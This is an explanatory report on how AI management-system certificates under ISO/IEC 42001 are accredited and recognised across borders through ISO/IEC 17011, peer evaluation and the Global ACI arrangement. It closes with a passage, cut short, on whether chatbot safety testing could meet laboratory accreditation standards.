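# International recognition of AI certificates: ISO/IEC 17011 and the IAF and ILAC arrangements

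## Who checks the certifier: the chain behind an AI certificate

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its artificial intelligence. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023. To show that it meets the standard, a company hires a certification body, or certifier, to audit it and issue a certificate. ISO does not certify companies itself. Certifiers are separate organisations, often commercial, and accreditation bodies, many of them national, assess whether they are fit for the job. The accreditation bodies also evaluate one another, and those that pass agree to treat each other's work as equivalent. Since 1 January 2026 a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), has run that agreement worldwide.

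Suppose a hospital in Australia wants to buy software that sorts emergency patients by urgency. A supplier in Germany offers an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence that it handles AI responsibly. The certificate shows who holds it, who issued it and when it expires, but not whether the auditors understood machine learning, how thorough they were, or whether the certifier had some reason to be lenient with a paying client.

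An accreditation body's logo on a certificate helps the hospital only if it knows how other countries regard that body. *Association of Accredited Certification Bodies (AACB)*, a page from the Asia Pacific Accreditation Cooperation's membership list, shows 63 full members that have signed the region's recognition arrangement and 7 associate members that have not. A certificate with an associate member's logo can look just as official as any other.

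### Certification, accreditation and recognition

People in ordinary business use these three words almost interchangeably, which causes a good deal of trouble.

In certification, a certifier audits a company's management system against a standard and attests that the system conforms. ISO (2025) classes the certification of AI management systems as third-party conformity assessment. Conformity assessment means showing that a product, system, person or organisation meets stated requirements, and "third-party" means that the assessor is neither the company nor its customer.

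An accreditation body assesses the certifier and attests that it is competent and impartial. According to Global ACI (2026), accreditation demonstrates these two qualities in certifiers, testing laboratories and inspectors.

Under Global ACI's Multilateral Recognition Arrangement (MRA), accreditation bodies recognise one another by agreeing to treat each other's accreditation programmes and competence as equivalent (Global ACI, 2026). An accreditation body that joins is a signatory only for the kinds of work on which its peers have evaluated it.

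So a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is certified, not accredited, although companies often claim accreditation. IQ-EQ (2025), an investor-services group, announced its ISO 42001 certification and in the next sentence called it "this accreditation". IQ-EQ's certifier may well be accredited, but readers can't tell from the announcement.

Recognition also does not guarantee that a certificate will be accepted abroad. Germany's national accreditation body, DAkkS (2026), points out that the arrangement leads to acceptance across borders only where a state's law refers to it, or where the parties to a voluntary scheme have agreed to it by contract. *Global ACI Recognition*, a page by the European co-operation for Accreditation (EA), therefore overstates the effect when it sums up the system as "Accredited once, accepted everywhere!" The Australian hospital is free to ignore an accredited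 German certificate, although the arrangement gives it a reason to accept one.

### The four links

The chain starts with the company, which has to meet ISO/IEC 42001. The certifier's auditors decide whether it does.

The certifier must meet two standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to all bodies that certify management systems, whether for quality, information security or AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025), adds requirements for those that certify AI management systems.

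An accreditation body oversees the certifier and works under ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies. Other accreditation bodies send a team to examine its work against that standard and the rules of the arrangement, a process called peer evaluation. Six regional groups, covering Europe, the Asia-Pacific, the Americas, the Arab countries, Africa and southern Africa, support these evaluations and are evaluated themselves. EA, the European group, says it is evaluated every four years in much the same way as a single national body.

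| Link | What it must meet | Who checks it | What a good result is called |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | ISO/IEC 42001 | Certifier | Certification |
| Certifier | ISO/IEC 17021-1 with ISO/IEC 42006 | Accreditation body | Accreditation |
| Accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17011 | Peers from other accreditation bodies | Recognition |
| Peers | Rules of the Global ACI arrangement | One another, through the regional groups and Global ACI | Continued recognition |

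The chain ends with accreditation bodies that evaluate each other, with no higher authority within the arrangement. They have a reason to be strict, because a weak member makes every other member's accreditation less credible. But they also have a reason to avoid harsh criticism, because their peers will later evaluate them.

Each assessment in the chain also has a narrow scope. The accreditation body assesses the certifier but does not repeat its audit of the company. The peers assess the accreditation body and have no reason to examine the German supplier or its software. The hospital therefore relies on a chain of assessments in which only the certifier has examined how the supplier manages AI.

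Any link in the chain can be missing. For example, a certifier can sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without accreditation. The latest edition of the main worldwide count, Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), is the first to cover ISO/IEC 42001. At the end of 2025, it counted more than 3.28 million valid certificates across all its standards. The survey includes only certificates from certifiers whose accreditation body has signed the arrangement, so the size of the unaccredited market in AI certificates is unknown.

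### What the certified company has shown

ISO/IEC 42001 describes an AI management system, which consists of the policies, roles, risk assessments and controls by which an organisation governs its AI. It applies to organisations of any size that provide or use products or services with AI in them, so a bank that uses a chatbot can seek a certificate, as can the firm that built it. ISO's *Information technology* (2023), which contains the standard's text, first requires top management to adopt an AI policy, provide resources and assign responsibilities. The organisation then sets criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, assesses what its AI could do to the organisation, individuals and societies, and chooses controls to deal with the risks it finds. It must compare these controls with a reference list in an annex and write a "statement of applicability" that justifies including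 or leaving out each one. Designated managers approve the plan for dealing with the risks and accept whatever risk remains. A further assessment covers how an AI system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people. Monitoring, internal audits, management reviews and the correction of failures follow, much as in ISO's standards for quality or information security, which share the same clause structure.

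All of this concerns management. The standard sets no pass mark for a model's behaviour, such as a maximum error rate, a benchmark score or a list of requests that a chatbot must refuse. The company decides which risks are tolerable. Suppose one maker of triage software accepts one missed emergency in a thousand and a competitor accepts one in a hundred. Both could hold valid certificates, provided that each had set its criteria through a proper process, acted on them and kept the records. Outside rules can narrow this freedom, since the AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, which may include legal limits. The hospital would have to look up those limits in the law.

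ISO/IEC 42001 deliberately sets no single threshold, and there is a decent case for this, because none could suit a hospital, a bank and a video-game studio at once. ISO instead leaves organisations to match the level of control to the particular use. However, buyers may mistake the certificate for a verdict on the product. Anyone who wants to know how often the triage software gets it wrong needs test results, which ISO/IEC 42001 certification does not replace.

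The scope of the AI management system is also worth checking, because the organisation sets it. If the scope covers only part of a larger company, the requirements apply only to that part. A certificate that covers only the supplier's customer-service chatbot would be of no use to the hospital.

### From IAF and ILAC to one organisation

The organisation for laboratories, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), came first. Its *From the Chair* dates the first conference of what became ILAC to October 1977, in Copenhagen. Certification had its own organisation, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF). The two set up their recognition arrangements in 2000, according to *The Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, a webinar page by the American accreditation body ANAB. The IAF Multilateral Recognition Arrangement (IAF MLA) mainly covered certifiers, including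 those that certify management systems, and the ILAC Mutual Recognition Arrangement (ILAC MRA) mainly covered testing and calibration laboratories and inspection bodies.

Because of the split, a national body that accredited both laboratories and certifiers had to join two organisations and sign two arrangements. AI work falls on both sides of the old split. A laboratory that tests a model would have come under ILAC's arrangement, and a certifier that audits the model's developer would have come under IAF's.

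In 2019 the members of IAF and ILAC voted to form a single organisation. IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026) gives administrative reasons: less duplicated effort, common policies and procedures, and more consistent application of standards across sectors and borders. The new body, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), registered in New Zealand as a not-for-profit society on 6 December 2024. At its second General Assembly, in Bangkok in October 2025, members took formal steps to wind down the old organisations. Global ACI began full operations on 1 January 2026 with its own arrangement, which has eleven scopes, from management system certification to biobanks. Existing accreditations kept their recognition through the change.

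Members joined in stages. ILAC's *Second General Assembly of the Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated marks major progress* (2025) put the total at 159 in October 2025. EA lists 195 members for January 2026, made up of 126 full members, 14 associate members, 49 stakeholder members and the 6 regional groups. The categories matter to a buyer because full members are the accreditation bodies that have signed the arrangement, while associate members, according to IAF (2025), run accreditation schemes but have not yet signed. Certifiers cannot join individually and can enter the system only through an accreditation body.

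The January list is no longer complete. Germany's DAkkS held back while European accreditation bodies sought changes to the new organisation's statutes, and joined only in September 2026, as a full member and signatory. Global ACI (2026) lists management system certification among DAkkS's scopes.

Global ACI's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026), a letter to regulators and other specifiers, recommends a model clause requiring certificates to come from bodies whose accreditation body has signed the new arrangement for the relevant standard and scope. If the Australian hospital had copied this clause into a tender in May 2026, the delay would have meant that the clause, read literally, excluded every supplier whose certifier held only a German accreditation, although nothing about those certifiers had changed since December.

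### Old marks and a new one

With permission, accreditation bodies and the certifiers they accredit may print a recognition mark on certificates beside the accreditation body's own symbol. Following the merger, Global ACI owns the ILAC MRA Mark and holds a licence for the IAF MLA Mark. It has also designed its own mark, which nobody may use yet.

The first plan was to introduce the new mark in each economy once its trademark registration came through. In April 2026 the General Assembly in Prague dropped that plan and paused the introduction. Members feared confusion and, according to *Transition to the Global ACI MRA Mark* (2026) from UKAS, the British accreditation body, harm to the competitiveness of certifiers and laboratories. For example, a certifier in a country with a slow trademark office would have kept issuing certificates with the old mark while its foreign rivals advertised the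 new one. In August, *Key Updates on the Transition to the Global ACI MRA Mark* (2026) from NATA, an Australian accreditation body, still described the introduction as paused, with registrations under way. The committee in charge has since chosen 1 May 2027 as the target date for launching a common mark, according to Global ACI's *Newsletter* of 25 November 2026.

For now, any recognition mark on a genuine AI certificate will be IAF's, even though IAF has stopped operating. A certificate from December 2026 that carried the new mark would therefore be suspect. IAF and ILAC still formally exist, largely to protect their marks, and will dissolve once the marks no longer need protection.

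Global ACI treats the old marks as equivalent to the new mark during the transition and expects their use to end on 1 January 2029, "or later if necessary". Certificates already in circulation will probably carry the old marks for longer, because UKAS expects a transition period of three to five years after the launch, so that nobody has to reissue a document just to change the logo. Counted from May 2027, that period would end between 2030 and 2032.

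## How an accreditation body and an AI standard are admitted to the arrangement

An AI certificate gets full recognition abroad only if other accreditation bodies have admitted the body that accredited the certifier to the arrangement, and the arrangement's members have admitted ISO/IEC 42001 as a standard it covers. The certificate held by the Australian hospital's German supplier could easily meet only one of these conditions. Germany's DAkkS has been a signatory for management system certification under the new arrangement since it joined Global ACI in September 2026, but ISO/IEC 42001 was not on the list of standards that Global ACI took over from IAF on 1 January.

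### What ISO/IEC 17011 demands

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2017), the second edition of ISO/IEC 17011, covers the competence, impartiality and consistent operation of accreditation bodies. These bodies generally get their authority from government and normally do not distribute profits.

Impartiality here means that the accreditation body has no conflicts of interest, or resolves them so that they do not affect its work. One obvious danger is consultancy, which under the standard includes writing a certifier's manuals, helping to run it and giving it specific advice on its procedures. An accreditation body that did any of this would later be assessing its own work. Another danger is financial, because certifiers pay the accreditation body's fees and it loses a customer when it withdraws an accreditation.

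The 2017 edition of ISO/IEC 17011 added competence criteria for staff and an annex on the knowledge and skills they need. Assessors don't have to know every field, because the accreditation body can assign a technical expert, who supplies specialist knowledge under an assessor's responsibility and does not assess independently. This suits AI, since few career assessors of certifiers will also have built a machine-learning system.

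In each accreditation cycle, the accreditation body carries out a planned set of assessments of the certifier, and a reassessment starts the next cycle. The body can read files, interview staff, visit unannounced or watch the certifier's auditors audit a client, which is called witnessing. The certifier must arrange witnessing on request and, where applicable, have contracts that oblige its clients to let the assessors in. The German supplier might therefore have the certifier's auditors on site to examine its AI management system while DAkkS's assessors observe the audit.

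If the certifier fails to meet the requirements, the accreditation body can suspend its accreditation (a temporary restriction on all or part of the scope), reduce it or withdraw it. The certifier can appeal. It must tell affected clients without undue delay, and after a withdrawal it must stop referring to the accreditation. Because suspension can be partial, a body could suspend a certifier's accreditation for AI certification without affecting its accreditation for quality-management certification. A certifier may claim accreditation only for the scope it holds, so accreditation for ISO 9001, the quality-management standard, does not cover its ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

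### Peer evaluation, step by step

A2, a joint IAF/ILAC document (2025), sets out the procedure for evaluating an accreditation body. The current edition dates from 10 September 2025 and becomes mandatory 18 months later. The 2023 edition also remains valid until 10 March 2027, under Global ACI's *Approved Resolutions Second General Assembly* (2025).

Under the new edition, an accreditation body normally applies in writing to its regional group and names the scopes it wants. It must already have taken at least one applicant through an accreditation procedure for each scope, whatever the outcome. A small team makes a preliminary visit if the group or the accreditation body thinks it necessary.

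The group's management committee then appoints a team from its register of evaluators, usually one for each type of accreditation. Nobody who has worked for or advised the applicant within the past three years may take part, and the applicant can object to the proposed team. If the group has no qualified evaluator yet for a recently added scope, the team may include a technical expert under supervision, which is probably how an AI scope would start.

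The evaluators receive the documents, including a detailed self-assessment, about three months before the visit, which should preferably last no more than a week. At the accreditation body's offices, they go through files and check how the body chooses assessors and experts, and whether their expertise matches the certifier's field. This may be the most useful check for AI, because the evaluators should be able to tell from the files whether anyone who understood machine learning took part.

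The evaluators also watch the accreditation body assess a certifier. For certification, they should attend only the part at the certifier's own office and not the audit at the AI company, so DAkkS's assessors are the last people in the chain who might see the company's premises. The evaluators normally witness work under every general standard, such as ISO/IEC 17021-1. The group may skip some standards after a risk analysis, provided that each re-evaluation covers at least half and two evaluations in a row cover them all.

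The team presents its findings at the closing meeting. The body must respond to each one by analysing its cause and extent and providing evidence of what it has corrected. A separate review group examines the report and the process. A decision-making group can then approve the body for the normal four-year cycle, approve it on conditions such as an earlier re-evaluation, or wait for more evidence.

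If a signatory leaves findings unaddressed, has critical failings or is the subject of substantiated complaints, the group can suspend it for up to six months or withdraw its status, entirely or for particular scopes. The group decides the consequences of a suspension case by case. The signatory may have to stop issuing accreditation documents that refer to the arrangement and warn the certifiers it has accredited, but it must continue to supervise them. After a withdrawal, it must apply again as a new applicant.

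### Would peers be strict with one another?

Evaluators have reasons to be lenient, because their own employers will also be evaluated and the pool of evaluators is small. The Asia Pacific Accreditation Cooperation (APAC), one of the regional groups, had 222 evaluators of all grades, including technical experts, for its 63 signatories in September 2025, according to APAC (2026). Promotion also depends partly on the bodies under evaluation, so an evaluator takes a small risk each time they write harsh findings. Under A2, a trainee becomes a full team member, and later a deputy leader and leader, after positive feedback from several people, including the bodies that the trainee has helped to evaluate.

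The body under evaluation also draws up the list of assessments that the team can choose to witness, so it could leave out its weakest assessors. Outsiders can't check the result, because reports are confidential unless the evaluated body asks to show one to a named party and the management committee agrees.

IAF and ILAC have safeguards against this. Besides the three-year bar on former staff and consultants, the same person should not lead two successive full evaluations of a body, and most of the team must be new at each re-evaluation. Neither the evaluators nor the evaluated body's staff take part in the decision. The team leader sets the criteria for the list of assessments to witness, and the team should avoid watching the same certifier and the same assessors twice in a row.

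These rules deal fairly well with friendships and old loyalties, but less well with the interest all accreditation bodies share in not embarrassing one another, because a new team still comes from other accreditation bodies.

IAF and ILAC do not appear to have published figures on peer-evaluation findings or suspensions. IAF's *Peer Evaluation Activities* lists the dates and scopes of the regional groups' evaluations, but not the findings. The 2025 entries in IAF's *GA Resolutions* record two new signatories and many scope extensions, but no suspension or withdrawal. EA did terminate one membership in November 2025, over an unpaid fee (EA, 2025).

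Even a pass rate would be hard to interpret, because a report on an applicant normally reaches the decision-makers only once the evaluators and the management committee agree that the applicant meets every requirement. Weak applicants' applications would be delayed or never reach a decision. A buyer has little more than the rules by which to judge how strict peer evaluation is.

### The five levels

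Accreditation bodies admit a peer to the arrangement for particular scopes, which the policy document IAF PL 3 sorts into five levels (IAF, 2025). Information security is a good comparison for AI because it has an entry at every level.

| Level | What it contains | Information security | AI management |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard for the accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17011 | ISO/IEC 17011 |
| 2 | Type of activity | Management system certification | Management system certification |
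| 3 | General standard for the certifier | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | ISO/IEC 17021-1 |
| 4 | Additional standard for certifiers in this field | ISO/IEC 27006 | ISO/IEC 42006 (not on IAF's final list) |
| 5 | Standard that the certified company meets | ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO/IEC 42001 (not on IAF's final list) |

Levels 2 and 3 form a main scope. Certificates under the same main scope count as "equally reliable" because their certifiers all work to the same general standard. Levels 4 and 5 form a sub-scope, though some sub-scopes have nothing at Level 4. Certificates under the same sub-scope count as "equivalent" because the companies that hold them also conform to the same specific standard.

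Suppose a buyer compares two ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, one from a certifier accredited by ANAB in the United States and the other from a certifier accredited by KENAS in Kenya. ANAB's *International Recognition* lists information security among its sub-scopes, and IAF recorded KENAS's extension to the same sub-scope in 2025. The arrangement therefore covers both bodies for that sub-scope, and the buyer has good reason to treat the certificates as interchangeable.

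The same two certifiers might also issue accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Peers have evaluated how ANAB and KENAS accredit management-system certifiers in general, including whether they check auditors' competence and independence. But IAF's *Scopes*, the final table on its archived website, lists neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor ISO/IEC 42006, although it covers anti-bribery, animal feed and sustainable seafood. In IAF's terms, accredited AI certificates were therefore equally reliable but not equivalent.

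A2 requires peer evaluators to sample files from the sub-scopes for which a body is a signatory. Because there is no AI sub-scope, a team could evaluate a body under the worldwide arrangement without opening an AI file. The evaluations of regional groups that IAF listed in July 2026 also did not include AI for any region. The one for EA was to look at management systems for energy, information security and medical devices, among other things.

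DAkkS or ANAB may have examined its AI certifiers very thoroughly, but the worldwide arrangement did not assign anyone abroad to confirm this.

The distinction could also decide a tender that uses the model clause from Global ACI's *Communication to Regulators about Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026), which requires the accreditation body to have signed "for the relevant standard and scope". An accredited AI certificate can qualify if the relevant standard is ISO/IEC 17021-1, but if it is ISO/IEC 42001, no certificate would have qualified under IAF's final list. A hospital that copies the clause should say which standard it means.

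### How a standard gets its sub-scope

Under PL 3, any member can propose a standard from a public body such as ISO. The committee in charge of the arrangement and IAF's executive committee must both approve the proposal. The executive committee then sets up a task force that includes at least the chairs of the arrangement, technical and user committees, or their representatives.

The task force checks the standard against a list of criteria, including whether it meets a real need, was written by consensus and fits with the standards already in the arrangement. Another criterion is whether leaving it out would threaten IAF's leadership in accreditation. ISO/IEC 42001 should pass without much trouble, because ISO and IEC developed it by consensus and ISO/IEC 42006 now accompanies it.

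If the task force and the executive committee are satisfied, the members vote at a General Assembly or electronically, and a successful standard joins the list by the last day of the vote. Regional groups and accreditation bodies can apply for the new sub-scope only after the technical committee has written any guidance the standard needs and the arrangement committee has decided whether peer evaluation needs extra preparation. PL 3 sets no overall deadline for these steps, although for privately owned schemes it gives the evaluating bodies 16 weeks to report.

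Two recent additions show roughly how long it can take to admit a standard. ISO published its anti-bribery standard, ISO 37001, in 2016 and its compliance standard, ISO 37301, in 2021. In October 2025, IAF's General Assembly noted that members had added both by letter ballot. The ballots probably took place earlier, because IAF's *Annex 1* already includes both standards in the arrangement's scope at the end of 2024. That would mean the anti-bribery standard was admitted about eight years after publication and the compliance standard about three.

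Accreditation bodies then had to extend their own recognition. By October 2025, IAF listed 24 of them for anti-bribery but only 3 for compliance, those of Austria, Italy and Greece. This is at least partly because the regional groups EA and APAC had both obtained the anti-bribery sub-scope, while the resolutions record the compliance sub-scope only for EA, to which all three bodies belong.

ISO/IEC 42001 would enter the arrangement around the end of 2026 at the pace of the compliance standard, and around the end of 2031 at the pace of the anti-bribery standard. Two cases are a poor basis for a forecast. These dates may also be too early, because both earlier standards had a companion document for certifiers from the year they came out, whereas ISO/IEC 42006, the companion to ISO/IEC 42001, followed 19 months after it. Counting from the companion document gives 2028 to 2033. Reform could shorten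 the wait, as IAF had a task force working on a better extension process and Global ACI has resolved to take its results into account.

### What Europe and the Asia-Pacific have done for AI

On 20 November 2025, EA's General Assembly made ISO/IEC 42006 mandatory as the Level 4 standard for accrediting certifiers of AI management systems. National bodies in EA now have to assess these certifiers against the same additional requirements. The resolution harmonises practice within Europe, but it could not add a sub-scope to the worldwide arrangement, because that requires a vote of the arrangement's members. EA also has a working group on AI, led jointly by people from the Turkish and Israeli accreditation bodies. EA's *Resolutions of the 60th General Assembly* (2026), adopted in May, put forward four more Level 4 documents, including one on privacy, for consideration under Europe's own recognition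 agreement, but added nothing on AI.

APAC's list of endorsed documents of 20 September 2025 already had ISO/IEC 42006 at Level 4 and ISO/IEC 42001 at Level 5, so the region has the AI sub-scope that IAF's table lacked. APAC also names AI management systems among the scopes of its regional recognition arrangement. A signatory must treat other signatories' accreditations as equivalent to its own, within its scope of recognition. Two APAC signatories recognised for AI would therefore have to treat each other's accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001 as equivalent.

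APAC's 2025 figures list AI management systems as a scope but do not give the number of accreditation bodies recognised for it. The list shows that a body can seek recognition for AI, but it does not show whether any particular body has it. To find out, a buyer has to look up the body in APAC's register of members, which gives the scopes and sub-scopes of each signatory.

The APAC entry doesn't show that worldwide recognition is close. APAC's list also includes standards for business continuity, facility management and IT services, and none of them appeared in IAF's final table. The regional sub-scope doesn't directly help the Australian hospital either, because DAkkS belongs to EA, not APAC. DAkkS has to apply ISO/IEC 42006, and the hospital's region recognises AI as a sub-scope, but IAF's final list had no worldwide AI sub-scope covering both regions.

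### The position under Global ACI

Global ACI took over the arrangement. In October 2025 its General Assembly resolved to recognise the schemes on IAF's list as of 31 December 2025, and kept PL 3 in force until a replacement is ready. ISO/IEC 42001 was not on that list, so it still had no worldwide sub-scope at the start of 2026.

The status is known only up to 1 January 2026. According to DAkkS, Global ACI planned to hold its next General Assembly in Panama in October 2026, and members can also vote electronically between meetings. No record of a 2026 vote on ISO/IEC 42001 has been found, so it is unclear whether the sub-scope now exists. Before relying on equivalence, the hospital should ask Global ACI for its current list of endorsed standards (FMRA-001) and check whether DAkkS has signed for AI, because a new sub-scope would not extend to DAkkS automatically.

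## How certifiers and test laboratories are accredited for AI work

National accreditation bodies started accrediting certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 before there was a worldwide AI sub-scope. Singapore opened its programme on 17 February 2025, five months before ISO published ISO/IEC 42006. According to the Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025), assessors would use the final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 in the meantime. Britain's UKAS ran a pilot with a first group of seven certifiers, and another twelve applied after them. BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026) reported in January that BSI was the first to be accredited.

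### From application to accreditation

A certifier that already audits information security and wants to add AI may need an AI client before it can apply for accreditation. IAS (2023), an American accreditation body, accepts only certifiers that have at least one certified customer in each sub-scope they ask for. The certifier therefore has to issue its first ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without accreditation, and that first client takes the risk that accreditation never comes. The rule is awkward, but it gives the assessors actual certification work to examine.

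Document review comes first. India's accreditation body, NABCB, uses a long checklist for this called the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*. The April 2026 edition reproduces clauses of ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 row by row. The certifier notes where its manuals address each clause, then NABCB's assessors mark the row yes or no and add comments. The form has room for two rounds of replies.

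Manuals only show what a certifier intends to do, so assessors also visit its office, where they can compare the manuals with the records that ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the certifier to keep. These records include evidence of each auditor's competence and the reasons for the length of each audit.

Next, the assessors watch the certifier's auditors at work. JASANZ, which accredits certifiers in Australia and New Zealand, treats the office visit and the witnessed audits as one stage of accreditation, according to its *Exploring Accreditation Standards*. A company's first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors study the design of the AI management system and decide whether the company is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they check whether the company follows its own policies and procedures. During its pilot, UKAS witnessed audits in Britain, the United States, China and India.

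People who took no part in the assessment then decide on the accreditation, as ISO/IEC 17011 requires. The accreditation they grant can be very broad. NABCB's *Accreditation Criteria For Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)* (2026) sets no sectors for AI, so one accreditation covers audits of both hospital software and video games. The Australian hospital could not learn from an Indian accreditation whether the certifier has auditors who know healthcare. The certifier has to determine for each client whether it has auditors who know that client's field.

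Oversight continues after the accreditation decision. ANAB works in five-year cycles, with office and witness assessments every year and a full reassessment at the end. A large certifier may carry out hundreds of audits a year, so the assessors see a small sample of them.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires competent auditors, enough audit time and impartial decisions, and ISO/IEC 42006 makes these requirements specific to AI. ANAB and UKAS now apply both standards to AI certifiers, according to ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* and UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*. NABCB also applies both.

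Under the clauses in NABCB's checklist, each auditor needs:

- education at university level
- four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems
- 24 hours of training that covers AI management system audits
- at least ten days of auditing, or three complete management system audits, within the past five years.

One year of experience with AI is not much, since an auditor could have spent it on sales forecasts for a retailer and then join a team that audits triage software. ISO/IEC 42006 partly makes up for this with requirements for the team as a whole. Together, its members must understand machine learning, data quality, bias and impact assessment, and they must cover the client's "technical area", meaning the kind of AI (such as language processing), its application (such as healthcare), or both. They must also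 be able to trace signs of serious harm back to the part of the management system that failed.

The team leader must normally have done supervised audits under someone who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few such supervisors can have existed in 2025. For up to two years after the year of publication, which seems to mean until the end of 2027, a leader may count three information-security audits instead. During that period, someone who meets the other criteria can lead the audit of an AI company without having audited one before.

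Another clause requires the client to declare, before the audit, any relevant information that it will not show, such as source code or raw data. The certifier then decides whether it can do a proper audit without that information. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the client grants access.

The certificate must also identify the version of the company's statement of applicability, which covers its choice of controls, and include a notice that the certificate does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The German supplier can advertise its certified management system, but it may not put the certifier's mark on the triage software.

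The certificate also states its scope, which can be very narrow. *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis* (2025), by the British certifier ISOQAR, gives a sample scope for a company that merely uses AI. It covers one cloud platform, on which sales and marketing managers check their own data.

### How long an audit takes

ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025) sets out the rules on audit time in a binding annex. NSAI, the Irish standards authority, which also certifies companies, says it calculates the time from the number of people involved in the AI life cycle, then adjusts the result by percentages for regulated sectors, complex AI systems, sensitive or high-risk uses and reliance on third parties.

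Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, from a commercial audit firm, gives starting figures that the firm attributes to ISO/IEC 42006. These are some of them, in auditor days:

| People in the AI life cycle | AI producer | AI developer or provider | AI user | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 46–65 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 9 | 17.5 |

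Suppose the German supplier has 52 full-time employees who build, test, run or oversee its AI, and 16 contractors who each spend half their time on it. Sensiba converts part-time work into full-time equivalents, so the headcount is 52 + (16 × 0.5) = 60. If the supplier counts as an AI producer, the first audit takes 10 auditor days before adjustments, or one working week for two auditors. The adjustments would probably add to those 10 days, because triage software is a high-risk use in a regulated sector.

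Surveillance audits then follow at least once a calendar year until recertification in the third year. Each takes a third of the initial time, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. Two visits of about 3.3 days each bring the total to roughly 16.7 auditor days before the recertification audit, including the initial audit. Between visits, the supplier must report major changes to its management system without delay, but it could replace the model inside the software and reasonably argue that the management system had not changed.

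The supplier's role greatly affects the audit time. As a developer, the same company would need only 7 days, or 30 per cent less. The two roles overlap, since ISOQAR lists the AI developer as a type of AI producer, and a client that pays by the day has a reason to prefer the shorter audit. The certifier has to identify the role and record its reasons for the audit time, and the accreditation body's assessors can check that record.

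### The client chooses and pays the auditor

ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids certifiers from offering management system consultancy, and ISO/IEC 42006 specifies what this means for AI. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management, and it may not act as a client's external data protection officer. It also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name. It may teach public courses that contain only generic information, and it may point out weaknesses during an audit as long as it does not recommend a specific solution.

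These rules stop a certifier from auditing its own work, but the company being certified still chooses and pays its certifier, and can move to another when the contract ends. A certifier known for refusing certificates will probably lose customers to a more lenient one. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certifiers not to let financial pressure compromise their impartiality, but it does not reduce that pressure.

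The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire private, regulator-approved auditors to measure their emissions. The researchers randomly chose 233 of the 473 plants in the experiment for a different system. Each of these plants got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund, and independent engineers rechecked a random sample of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

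Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air. The engineers took their own measurements and found that 59 per cent did. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

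The client chooses the certifier and pays it directly. The certifier picks the audit team, but the client can object to individual members. Accreditation therefore provides neither random assignment nor central payment.

Accreditation provides a weak form of back-check. Assessors read files, watch audits and may arrive unannounced. In Gujarat, by contrast, the engineers went back to the plant and repeated the measurement, and the auditor did not know in advance which readings they would choose. When an assessor witnesses an AI audit, any auditor will be on their best behaviour, and nobody routinely repeats the audit afterwards.

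The results may not fully carry over to certifiers. The experiment tested the three reforms together, so it cannot show how much honesty is lost when two of them are missing. Certifiers also have more to lose than a small pollution auditor, because without accreditation they would struggle to sell certificates to serious buyers. ISO/IEC 17021-1 also requires someone other than the auditors to make the certification decision, although that person works for the same certifier and depends on the same fees.

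AI is a harder case than emissions testing in one respect: a second instrument can contradict a false emissions reading, but when an auditor accepts a thin risk assessment, a second auditor can offer only a different judgement. The objection therefore seems largely right: accreditation can catch an incompetent certifier fairly well, but a competent and lenient one much less well.

### Could a test of a chatbot meet ISO/IEC 17025?

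Tests of the AI itself would at least produce numbers that someone else can check. Laboratories are accredited for specific tests under a different standard, ISO/IEC 17025. Its most important requirements here are validated methods, measurement uncertainty, traceability and proficiency testing.

In a common kind of safety test, a laboratory sends a chatbot harmful requests, and a second language model grades each reply as harmful or harmless. If the laboratory sends 400 requests and the second model grades 20 replies as harmful, the measured rate is 5 per cent.

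Validation means showing that a method is fit for its intended use. The laboratory could have human experts grade a sample of the replies and compare their grades with the model's. It could also reword the requests to see whether the result stays the same. It is much harder to show that the 400 requests resemble what real users will try. If the developer trained the chatbot on the same requests, the rate may be low only because of that training.

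Measurement uncertainty is easier, at least in part. If the requests are a random sample from a larger set, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400), or about 1.1 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval is roughly 2.9 to 7.1 per cent.

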